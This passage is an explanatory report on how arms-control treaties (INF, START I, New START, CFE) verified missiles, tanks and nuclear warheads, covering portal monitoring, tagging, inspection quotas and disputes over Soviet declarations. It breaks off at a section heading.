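Negotiators had faced a similar problem in telling the Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile that it allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had physically similar first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the factory in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages, hidden inside sealed canisters, differed in length by only 20 centimetres (2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25). An SS-20 in an SS-25 canister might have spent years at an SS-25 base without anyone outside the Soviet Union noticing.

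In July 1988, the United States began portal monitoring at the factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s. Up to 30 Americans could watch its exits and patrol its perimeter around the clock for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

The layout of the Votkinsk plant made monitoring manageable. Anything big enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through one gate, with at most one road and one railway line. The plant could have only two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could not land inside except in an emergency.

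At the main gate, the procedure depended on the size of the load and on what the Soviet side declared:

- If a vehicle was too small or too light to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage, it left without further checks.
- If it was big and heavy enough but the plant declared no missile, the Americans could look inside. The plant then had to show that any large container or covered object was harmless.
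- If the plant declared a missile, the Americans could weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages.

The eight openings could deter cheating, but they would not have been enough on their own. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67%. The imaging mattered more because it could cover every missile that left.

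The X-ray imaging machine, CargoScan, arrived late. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it was the only part of the verification behind schedule, and opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace.

CargoScan then caused the worst dispute of the monitoring. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side, which had not yet accepted CargoScan as ready, would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant watch in a building in the American compound while their governments argued. On 9 March plant officials announced that it was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested and used his right to have the canister opened. The Federation of American Scientists reports that two more missiles left the same day after a manual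 inspection but without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month CargoScan was working under revised procedures.

The rule about opening canisters gave Peterson a second method when the first one failed, though he could use it only eight times a year. The dispute also showed how far the inspectors depended on their hosts. They could object to a departing railcar, but they could not stop it. And the monitors at Votkinsk could say nothing about missiles built before they came or assembled somewhere else. (Proposals for watching chip factories in the same way would have these limits too.)

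### A mobile regiment under START I

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, allowed mobile intercontinental missiles carrying up to 1,100 warheads in total. Inspectors therefore had to verify a limit on weapons designed to be hard to find. To make this possible, the treaty assigned each launcher to a small home area and regulated the reasons for leaving it (*START I*, Equipo Nizkor's copy).

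Under START I, a regiment of nine SS-25 launchers was based in a *restricted area* of at most five square kilometres. This area could hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile, and its garages could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. The surrounding *deployment area* could cover up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly less than England, and contain at most one base for road-mobile missiles. An analyst looking for the regiment could start with the restricted area.

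The launchers could leave home for four reasons:

| Reason for leaving | How far | Time limit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | Within the deployment area | None | None on the number of road-mobile launchers |
| Relocation | Beyond the deployment area if necessary | 25 days | 15% of deployed road-mobile launchers or five, whichever was greater, away at once |
| Exercise dispersal | Within the deployment area | 30 days | At most two in any two calendar years |
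| Operational dispersal | Beyond the deployment area if necessary | None | None |

Routine movements covered everyday activity such as driving out to train. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists a message for each rail-mobile launcher that left its garrison on a routine movement, but none for road-mobile launchers. So on an ordinary day, the United States might not have known how many of the nine launchers were out.

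Relocation was a move to another place, and the owner had to give notice of both the departure and the arrival. In a force of 300 launchers, no more than 45 could be outside their restricted areas for relocation at once. Without such a limit, a country could have declared half its force "relocating", leaving inspectors unable to count those launchers in their garages.

In an exercise dispersal, the regiment scattered as it would in a war. The owner had to announce the start and the end. During the exercise, the other side could not choose the base for a routine data or warhead inspection, or ask to see its launchers in the open. In return, if the other side had already chosen a base for such an inspection, the owner could not begin an exercise there until the inspection was over. After the exercise, inspectors could visit and check that the launchers at the base plus those still away equalled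 the declared number. If a base had 27 declared launchers and two were still away, inspectors should find 25, and a 26th would be one too many.

Operational dispersal was for a real crisis. The owner could send out any number of launchers for any length of time, and could suspend notifications, inspections and displays. The count could therefore lapse when each side most wanted information about the other. But neither government was likely to accept a rule that obliged it to report where its missiles were hidden as a war approached. The parties agreed that these dispersals would be rare, and the treaty set out how to restore the count afterwards. Notifications had to resume within three days of the notice that the dispersal was over, and the right to inspect returned after four days. For 30 days the other side could also make up to two extra requests for displays.

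### Spare missiles and open roofs

START I capped spare ("non-deployed") missiles and launchers for mobile systems because a crew can reload a truck after firing. Each side could have at most 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, including up to 125 for rail launchers. It could also have at most 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, including up to 18 rail launchers. A country that held the maximum of both and loaded every spare launcher in a crisis would have gained 110 ready missiles and had 140 left for reloading.

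Other rules made reloading slow. A base's maintenance facility could hold only two spare missiles and two spare launchers of each type, and had to store the missiles apart from the launchers. Storage depots for a type of missile had to be at least 100 kilometres from any area where road-mobile launchers of that type operated. The treaty also banned equipment for rapid reloading and banned practising rapid reloads.

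Each side could ask the other to display its launchers in the open, where satellites could see them. The INF Treaty had introduced a temporary version of this for bases with road-mobile intercontinental missiles, apparently in part because an SS-20 could have been hidden there. The owner had six hours to open the garage roofs and bring out the loaded launchers, and had to leave them in view until twelve hours after the request.

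START I gave the owner more time than the INF Treaty did. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. Garage roofs had to be open, with each launcher beside its garage or halfway out of it. One request could cover restricted areas at a single base that were home to up to 10% of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers. Each side had seven requests a year for road-mobile launchers, trains and bombers combined, and could choose the same base no more than twice. Even if it used all seven on road-mobile launchers, it would see at most 70% of them in a year, and never more than 10% at once.

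A display covered only the launchers that were at their base. If a satellite saw seven in an area with nine declared, the other two might have been out on a routine movement, but ten would have been a violation. Displays could not expose an extra launcher hidden in the forest, and twelve hours was long enough to drive one there. Hiding it there was not in itself a breach, because the ban on concealment exempted normal practices at missile bases and in deployment areas.

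### Would tags have solved the problem?

Two years before START I, Fetter and Garwin proposed tagging missiles so that finding a single launcher could reveal a violation. The inspecting side would make exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed missiles, and each permitted missile would carry one. Any missile without a valid tag would be evidence of a violation. This would turn the limit into a ban on untagged missiles, with most of the advantages of the INF Treaty's total ban on the missiles it covered.

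In one example, inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have 50 and move them around. Visiting every site at once would settle the number, but would require many inspectors and reveal where all the missiles were. With tags, inspectors can visit one site at a time and check each missile they find without knowing the total.

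Fetter and Garwin also estimated how often random searches would succeed. Suppose a country hides 100 untagged missiles in its deployment areas. Each inspection covers 1% of the ground, and inspectors find any particular missile in that 1% with a probability of 20%. One inspection therefore finds a given missile with a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. After four inspections a year for two years, the chance of having found at least one of the 100 is:

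1 − (1 − 0.002)^(100 × 8) ≈ 0.80

The formula does not include the number of permitted missiles, so the search works equally well under a limit of 50 or 5,000. But the chance of finding an illegal missile depends heavily on how many there are, and falls to about 15% if there are ten instead of 100.

The argument depends on tags that nobody can copy. A perfect forgery makes an illegal missile look legal, so inspectors learn no more from a sighting than they would without tags. Forgeries that inspectors recognise half the time do less damage, lowering the chance of discovery in the example from 80% to 55%. Fetter and Garwin suggest several defences. An electronic tag could hold a list of secret numbers and erase each one after reporting it, so recording one answer would not help a forger with the next. Inspectors could photograph the random pattern of glitter in a patch of glue, which is easy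 to make and very hard to reproduce. Fetter and Garwin also propose offering a prize to any citizen who could beat the system before governments relied on it.

An owner might also cheat by moving a genuine tag from one missile to another. Attaching the tag with a glue that changes colour when someone tries to dissolve it could expose this. The tag would probably have to go on the missile's canister, because a tag on the missile itself could disturb its flight. Unless the canister also had a seal, the owner could swap the permitted missile for an illegal one. Some owners may refuse to have anything attached to a weapon, and *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the idea of keeping the tag beside it instead.

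Tags cannot reveal a missile that inspectors never see. Fetter and Garwin accept this, but argue that a secret stock would be expensive and risky. If inspectors checked tags at the doors of the ordinary depots and repair shops, untagged missiles could not go there, so a cheating country would need a second, hidden set of facilities and many more people who knew about the missiles. This is a good argument against a large secret force, which would need regular maintenance, but a weaker one against a few dozen missiles in a tunnel. It is also weaker under a ceiling than under a ban, because crews can train on the legal weapons and then use the hidden ones, as Fetter and Garwin point out for tanks and other conventional weapons.

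They also doubt that inspectors would ever find an untagged missile on a visit, because a government that knew one was there would delay or refuse the visit. The other side could then point only to the refusal, while the world might have come to accept only an untagged missile as proof. Still, a government with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be some evidence of a violation.

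START I used a simpler version of the idea. Every missile for a mobile launcher had to carry a unique identifier, which the owner reported to the other side. A serial number is much easier to copy than a pattern of glitter. Inspectors could have caught an illegal missile with a copied number only by finding the same number in two places or noticing that the real missile was supposed to be elsewhere.

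### What New START dropped

New START extended identifiers to silo-based and submarine missiles and to bombers, but it dropped most of the special rules for mobile missiles. It did not limit the size of the areas where launchers were based and moved around, the number of relocations, or the number of spare mobile missiles as a separate category. Neither side could ask the other to open the roofs of its launcher shelters. The American monitors had already left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired.

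Republican opponents in the Senate objected most to the end of American monitoring at the Votkinsk factory, where Americans had counted new mobile missiles as they came out for two decades. The United States would now have to rely on Russia to announce them. The Obama administration replied that the identifiers, the 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant and the inspections at bases would together be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives a more general defence. START's designers had wanted to detect and deter cheating as well as confirm the declared numbers, but after the Cold War each country might have more confidence that the other meant to comply.

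That confidence ended in 2023, when Russia stopped sending notifications, including advance notice of new missiles. Resident monitors at Votkinsk would also have needed Russia's permission, and Russia would hardly have let Americans stay at a missile factory after closing its bases to them, so the loss of notifications doesn't prove the critics right. But the monitors would have provided an independent count of every mobile missile that came through the factory gate until they went home.

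## Tanks and artillery in storage and transit under the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on 19 November 1990, covered about 200,000 weapons, compared with about 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. Most were tanks, guns and armoured vehicles, which armies move to exercises, send for repair and leave in depots for years. The negotiators drew a boundary around Europe and counted almost every weapon inside it, whatever its condition, instead of tracking each one.

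### Five categories and one boundary

The treaty covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including only part of Turkey, so weapons in North America or Soviet Asia did not count. The five categories it limited were battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty defines the main ground weapons by their physical characteristics. A tracked battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unloaded and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres, while artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

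The treaty came into force in July 1992, and each alliance then had 40 months to get below the same ceilings:

| Category | Each alliance | Of these, in active units | Any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit | 5,150 |
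| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit | 1,500 |

The treaty also limited ground weapons by zone. Each alliance could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units in central Europe (Germany, Poland and their neighbours), 10,300 in a larger zone around it, and 11,800 in a still larger one. The zones were nested, so an alliance could move tanks away from the centre but could not mass them there. A separate limit of 4,700 covered the northern and southern flanks, from Norway to the Caucasus.

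### What did not count

Article III of the treaty counts every weapon in the five categories inside the boundary, with seven exceptions. Each exception applies only if it fits the country's "normal practices". The limits come from the treaty, and the reporting rules from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*:

| Exempt weapons | Limit | Yearly report |
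|---|---|---|
| Under manufacture, including factory tests | None | None |
| Used only for research and development | None | Total in each category |
| In historical collections | None | None |
| Decommissioned and awaiting disposal | 250 or 1% of the country's holdings, whichever is greater, at no more than eight sites | Numbers, types and locations |
| Awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it | No limit on numbers; away from declared sites, or at no more than ten of them and kept distinguishable | Totals, and locations of larger stocks |
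| Some armoured vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces | 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles; no limit on personnel carriers | Numbers by site or region |
| Crossing the area between two places outside it | Seven days | None, unless they stay longer |

The transit exemption covered a tank only if it was passing through the treaty area, for example on its way from the United States to the Persian Gulf. The exemption ended if the tank waited in a port for more than a week. An American tank on a train across Germany to a new base in Bavaria still counted, because it never left the area.

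The disposal exemption helped armies modernise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, it let countries at or near their limits take a small number of old weapons out of the count and bring in new ones before scrapping the old.

The export exemption was easier to abuse because it had no limit on numbers or time. A country with 1,000 surplus tanks could have kept them and declared them to be for export. It had to explain an unusually high number in the Joint Consultative Group, the parties' forum for disputes, only if it was asked and had reported such numbers in more than two annual exchanges in a row. It could therefore go about two years without having to explain.

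### Storage behind a fence

The ceiling for all tanks was 3,500 higher than the ceiling for tanks in active units. An alliance could use this margin only for tanks kept in *designated permanent storage sites*. Tanks stored anywhere else counted as active, even if they had not been used for years.

A designated site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could contain warehouses and workshops but no firing range or training area. Only guards, operators and maintenance staff could be based there. Each owner reported the site's coordinates and the number of weapons of each type inside.

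The owner had to notify every other party at least 42 days before removing weapons from storage, giving the numbers, destination, purpose and return date. The weapons had to return within 42 days of leaving unless they had gone to a factory for rebuilding. Each alliance could have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 guns out of storage under this rule at any time. These weapons still counted as stored, so an alliance at its limits could legally have had 17,050 tanks outside storage sites.

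An alliance could have had somewhat more tanks out of storage because of an exception for maintenance. An owner could remove up to 10% of a site's tanks, or ten tanks if that was fewer, without telling anyone. If an alliance had spread its 3,500 stored tanks evenly over 35 sites, it could have had another 350 out unannounced. This was only a tenth of the stored force, and the rest could not leave legally without six weeks' warning. There was no such warning under New START, because owners could report a missile's return to its silo up to five days afterwards.

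The limits on equipment in active units caused the most trouble on the flanks. Russia, which inherited part of the Soviet allowance there, could have 700 tanks in active units and another 600 in storage. In 1993 its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a change to the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, the general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 guns from the limits so that it could field another mechanised division. Russia missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the flank limits.

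### Keeping track between inspections

Every December, each country sent the others a list of its units, giving each unit's location and the number of weapons of each type it would hold on 1 January. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10% or more during the year, the country had five days to report the change. A country could therefore add up to eight tanks to a regiment of 90 without reporting it. Weapons that entered or left Europe appeared only in yearly totals, and those that left and returned within seven days did not appear at all.

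The lists gave no serial numbers for tanks. Inspectors recorded serial numbers mainly when a country scrapped or converted weapons, to confirm afterwards that these were the same weapons they had seen before the work began. For tanks in service, they had to rely on the host's explanation of any difference from the list.

If inspectors found 110 tanks at a regiment that had declared 90, the host had to state where the extra 20 had come from, when they had left and arrived, and how long they would stay. If tanks were missing, the host had to give their temporary location. When the difference was more than 15%, as in this example, the inspectors could go directly to the place the host had named and check the tanks there. This reduced the risk of counting the same tanks at two bases or missing them at both.

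Inspectors could also follow a shipment. In November 2001 Russia finished removing its tanks, armoured vehicles and heavy artillery from Moldova. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Weapons Reductions in Moldova* gives a total of 364 weapons, of which Russia destroyed 239 there and took the other 125 home. The Jamestown Foundation reported that international observers watched the last trains being loaded and planned to inspect the same trains on arrival in Russia. Inspectors can follow a few trains this way, but no inspectorate could have followed every tank that moved in Europe.

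### How many inspections a country had to accept

Each country's inspection quota depended on its number of *objects of verification*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* defines these mainly as regiments, brigades and separately located battalions that hold weapons covered by the treaty, along with storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields. One base could contain several objects. According to the Federation's *Treaty Periods*, negotiators concluded that there were too many sites to visit them all in the first 120 days, so they settled for a sample.

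A country with 1,000 objects of verification had to accept:

| Period | Quota | Inspections | Of these, challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 200 | Up to 30 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 100 | Up to 15 |
| 120 days after the reductions | 20% | 200 | Up to 30 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 150 | Up to 34 |

If five of the 1,000 objects held more weapons than declared, 200 random visits to different objects would have had about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. In a later year with 150 visits, the chance would have been about 56%.

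Inspection quotas were based on the number of objects of verification a country declared, so countries had a reason to declare fewer. In October 1990 the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, informally told other diplomats to expect 1,600 at signature. The Soviet data books, which arrived a day before the signing, listed fewer than 1,000. Because the first-round quota was 20% of declared objects, this cut the number of inspections from 320 to fewer than 200, although the territory to be watched was just as large.

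### Declared sites and challenge inspections

For a declared site, the inspecting country gave at least 36 hours' notice of its team's arrival without naming the site, according to the Dutch government's *Section II. General Obligations* (1993). The team named the site between one and 16 hours after landing. The host could not refuse the inspection, but it could take six hours to prepare and normally had to get the team there within nine hours. The team, of up to nine people, chose one object of verification and had up to 48 hours to inspect it and the shared parts of the base.

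The access rules reflected the size of the weapons. Hosts could keep inspectors out of rooms whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, and out of containers with any dimension under two metres. They could also cover sensitive equipment, but had to declare whether a tank or other relevant weapon was underneath. These rules protected many secrets with little effect on the count, since it's hard to hide a tank in a room with only narrow doors.

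A challenge inspection covered places that were not on the list. The inspecting country could pick any area of up to 65 square kilometres, no more than 16 kilometres across, and inspect it for up to 24 hours. France would divide into more than 8,000 such areas, so choosing at random would have been almost useless. A country needed a tip or a satellite photograph to know where to send its inspectors.

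The host had two hours to accept or refuse the inspection. If it refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. The refused inspection did not count against any quota, and the team could choose another place. A refusal might arouse suspicion, but it did not violate the treaty, so a country with hidden tanks could legally keep inspectors from seeing them.

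### The 57,300 weapons that went east

When the parties exchanged their data on 18 November 1990, the Soviet figures were far lower than many delegates expected. An account from the Federation of American Scientists compares them with the Soviet holdings of July 1988:

| | July 1988 | November 1990 | Fall | Moved beyond the Urals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 | 16,400 |
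| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 | 25,000 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 77,910 | 57,300 |

The last column comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) and covers the period from January 1989 to the signing. The Soviet Union sent some of the weapons to units in the east and put most of the others in storage.

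American officials at first told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats replied that the missing weapons had mostly gone to Asia. They also said that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks. That is close to the 4,486 tanks left over when the transfers are subtracted from the fall in tank numbers. The transfers explain only about 56% of the fall in armoured vehicles, a smaller share than for tanks. By January 1991 American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items, and the argument over whether the Soviet Union had lied about these weapons faded.

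The treaty limited the Soviet Union to 13,150 tanks. It would have had to destroy or convert about 28,400 tanks if it had still had its 1988 force in Europe, compared with about 7,500 from the force it declared in 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* gives evasion as one reason for the drop, along with Soviet unilateral cuts and agreements to withdraw from eastern Europe. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty" but potentially threatening because it lay just outside the boundary (Hansard, 1991).

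On 14 June 1991, in Vienna, the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 guns east of the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 weapons were about a quarter of the number moved. It also promised to report where it kept the stored weapons and not to store them in sets ready for whole military units, because that would have made it easier to return them quickly. Other countries got no right to inspect and had to rely on "sufficient visible evidence", which in practice meant wreckage that satellites could photograph.

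Russia took over the pledge but missed the deadline, blaming a lack of money. It had eliminated 1,264 tanks, 685 armoured vehicles and 3,453 guns, or 37% of the total, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline*. General Dmitri Kharchenko argued that the rest posed no threat because weather and neglect had ruined it.

In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000 and more evidence from Russia, which would supply documents, leave hatches and engine covers open on vehicles damaged by the weather, and invite foreign experts to examine the equipment before it was scrapped. Russia eventually reached the total of 14,500 weapons but, the Arms Control Association reported, still had 2,300 tanks to destroy, apparently because it had destroyed more of the other weapons than it had promised. Twelve years after the original pledge, Russia announced that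 it had destroyed the remaining tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that the United States and its NATO allies confirmed this. They confirmed only the destruction, and the treaty never gave them a count of the other weapons in the east that they could check on the ground.

### Tanks that joined the navy

The Soviet data of November 1990 also left out weapons that were still in Europe. The high command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. It also classed armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment:

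| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

These 5,439 weapons made up nearly all the items still in dispute after the Soviet Union corrected its data in February 1991. The original data had omitted more than 6,000 items, including some held by internal security and other organisations.

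The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet argument because Article III covered "all" weapons in the five categories, and none of its seven exceptions mentioned navies. Accepting the argument would also have made the limits meaningless, because any country could have met its ceiling by transferring tank units to its navy. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, told the American negotiator, James Woolsey, that the weapons might belong in some future naval treaty. Woolsey replied that the United States would accept this only "over my dead body". Secretary of State James Baker then announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

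General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, brought a compromise to Washington in May 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) contains the final terms. The navy could keep its 933 tanks, but they counted towards the Soviet limit of 13,150, leaving 12,217 for the other Soviet forces. The same rule applied to the naval armoured vehicles and guns. The Soviet Union also had to eliminate or convert an additional 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles stayed exempt, but their number could not grow and all had to be personnel carriers.

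Of the 933 additional tanks, the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert half in Europe. The American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* reports that the Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467. The Soviet Union could move the other 466 east, where it would destroy or convert an equal number. Another 753 vehicles needed only new interiors. Workers would remove the seats on one side and weld in ammunition racks, turning each personnel carrier into a "look-alike" that the treaty did not limit.

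Neither side gave up its reading of Article III. The settlement counted the naval weapons but gave other countries weaker means of checking them. Naval units were not objects of verification, so they did not increase the inspection quota, and inspectors could see them only through challenge inspections. The Soviet Union promised "effective verification" and the same detailed data as for its army, but it could still refuse a challenge inspection under the ordinary rules.

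### Suspension and withdrawal

The treaty's ceilings for two alliances stopped making sense as former Warsaw Pact members joined NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a revision, published by the OSCE (Europe's main security forum), that would have removed the division into blocs. NATO members did not ratify it, mainly because Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, so it never came into force.

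Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and skipped that month's data exchange, though it voluntarily provided a separate report. NATO's 22 treaty members criticised the suspension but continued to meet their own obligations for the time being, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia had been hosting about 50 inspections a year. Without Russia's data, the other countries no longer had a current list for calculating quotas or choosing sites.

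Russia withdrew from the treaty altogether on 7 November 2023. The United States announced that it would suspend all its obligations toward every other party from 7 December, citing the withdrawal and Russia's war against Ukraine (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023). NATO members announced that they were suspending participation too (Interfax-Ukraine, *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7*). Germany's suspension took legal effect in April 2024 (German Federal Foreign Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)*, 2025). Belarus gave notice of suspension in June 2024 (Dutch government, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*), and the Dutch government received a notice from Kazakhstan in December 2025.

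The treaty still formally exists, and any parties that have not suspended it must send one another the December data, but the countries with the largest forces no longer have to. The Vienna Document, a separate OSCE agreement, still provides for a yearly exchange of information about armed forces, but it does not limit how many tanks or artillery pieces a country may have.

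## Nuclear warheads in storage

Inspectors under the CFE Treaty could count tanks by sight while learning few of the owner's secrets. Nuclear warheads are harder to count because they are much smaller, usually sit in containers inside guarded bunkers, and have secret designs. The US–Russian treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, bombers and launchers. New START did count the warheads on deployed missiles, but Podvig (2023) points out in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* that it did not limit warheads in storage or require either country to reveal anything about them. No US–Russian treaty has verified either side's total number of warheads.

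### How many warheads are in storage

Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimate the size of each arsenal from public information. Their table for early 2026, in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, gives these figures:

| Warheads | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,796 | 1,770 |
| In reserve | 2,604 | 1,930 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | 1,342 |
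| Total | 5,420 | 5,042 |

About two-thirds of each arsenal is in reserve or retired. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries have 12,187 warheads, of which 4,012 are deployed. "Deployed" is broader here than under New START because it includes about 200 Russian weapons stored at bomber bases and about 100 American bombs at air bases in Europe.

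To estimate Russia's long-range ("strategic") warheads, analysts count launchers, largely from satellite photographs, and multiply by an assumed number of warheads for each. For example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) assumes that the Bulava submarine missile, which can carry six warheads, carries four, and that one of the eight submarines armed with it is always in overhaul. The other seven submarines, with 16 missiles each, then account for 448 warheads. If each missile carried six, the total would be 672.

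While New START was operating, analysts could compare such estimates with the totals Russia declared. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, now estimate that Russian missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, 46 more than the treaty allowed, although they think Russia has stayed within the limit. So even the estimate of deployed warheads may be off by several dozen.

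The estimate for shorter-range ("non-strategic") weapons is much less certain. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has about 1,794, all stored apart from their launchers. Nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so multiplying launchers by warheads per launcher would overstate the total. For several years, American intelligence agencies have given a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

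In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, not counting retired ones. It was the first such figure from the US government in more than 30 years. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their estimate of non-strategic warheads, which is the main reason their stockpile total rose to 4,400. The two totals are therefore not independent, and their closeness is weak evidence that either is right. The researchers warn that government and private reports can end up citing one another in a circle.

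If a treaty limited each country to 4,000 warheads of all kinds, a few hundred extra Russian warheads could go undetected because of this uncertainty. Inspectors would need a baseline declaration and some way to check it.

### Access that reassures and access that exposes

Inspectors could check stored warheads by opening the containers and measuring what is inside, but a rival could learn from the measurements how the weapon works. The energies of a warhead's gamma rays show which materials it contains, its neutrons help show how much plutonium there is, and an image shows how the parts fit together. Inspectors who visit the depot also see the entrances, the guards and which bunkers are in use, and this information would help someone planning an attack.

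Monitoring has to assure each country that the other is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the country being monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of doing both is the main obstacle to arms control in general. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes the danger as the risk that the information will reveal other capabilities or targets.

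Suppose access runs on a scale from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 10, where they can go anywhere and measure anything. If the rival needs at least 6 to feel sure and the owner can safely allow no more than 4, they cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer smaller arsenals. Better technology could help by reducing the access the rival needs or increasing the access the owner can safely allow. Some objections to inspecting AI data centres have the same form.

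The argument against disclosing storage locations is strongest for a small arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads, and a full list of where it keeps them would be close to a list of targets for a disarming strike. Keeping locations secret matters less for Russia. Satellites can recognise its depots by their distinctive fences and bunkers, and Podvig notes that Russia gave the United States information about the depots when the two countries worked together to make them more secure. Russia risks more by revealing warhead numbers and designs than by revealing locations.

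It's hard to distinguish a government that cannot safely accept inspections from one that doesn't want them. When the United States and Russia briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads in 2020, Russia said the "intrusive verification measures" that the Americans proposed were unacceptable. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict that response, but Russia could also have responded that way because it had little interest in the freeze.

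One partial solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the full measurement but displays only a result such as "warhead" or "no warhead". The United Kingdom and Norway worked on one together, according to a UK government report (2010). The owner has to trust that the device won't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to show the result the owner wants. The four methods below avoid or reduce the need to examine the inside of a warhead.

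### Sealed and tagged containers

The simplest method treats each closed container as one warhead:

1. The owner puts every warhead in a container and declares how many there are.
2. Inspectors attach a numbered tag to each container and a seal across its lid.
3. The owner reports every movement by tag number.
4. On later visits, inspectors check that the tags match the records and that nobody has broken the seals.

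After the first visit, inspectors can follow the containers without learning anything more about the contents. The first visit is the weak point, because inspectors have to take the owner's word for what is inside or use something like an information barrier.

How much an owner gains by declaring a container that holds no warhead depends on the agreement. Under a simple ceiling, it gains little, because the container uses up part of its allowance. Under an agreement to dismantle warheads, an owner could declare 1,000 containers of which 200 held dummies, scrap the dummies, and claim to have cut its arsenal by a fifth.

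Servicing is another problem because technicians have to break the seal each time they work on a warhead, and inspectors then need a way to confirm that the same warhead went back in. Owners also have safety concerns about attaching foreign equipment to a nuclear weapon, and may worry that a tag contains a hidden sensor.

### Buddy tags

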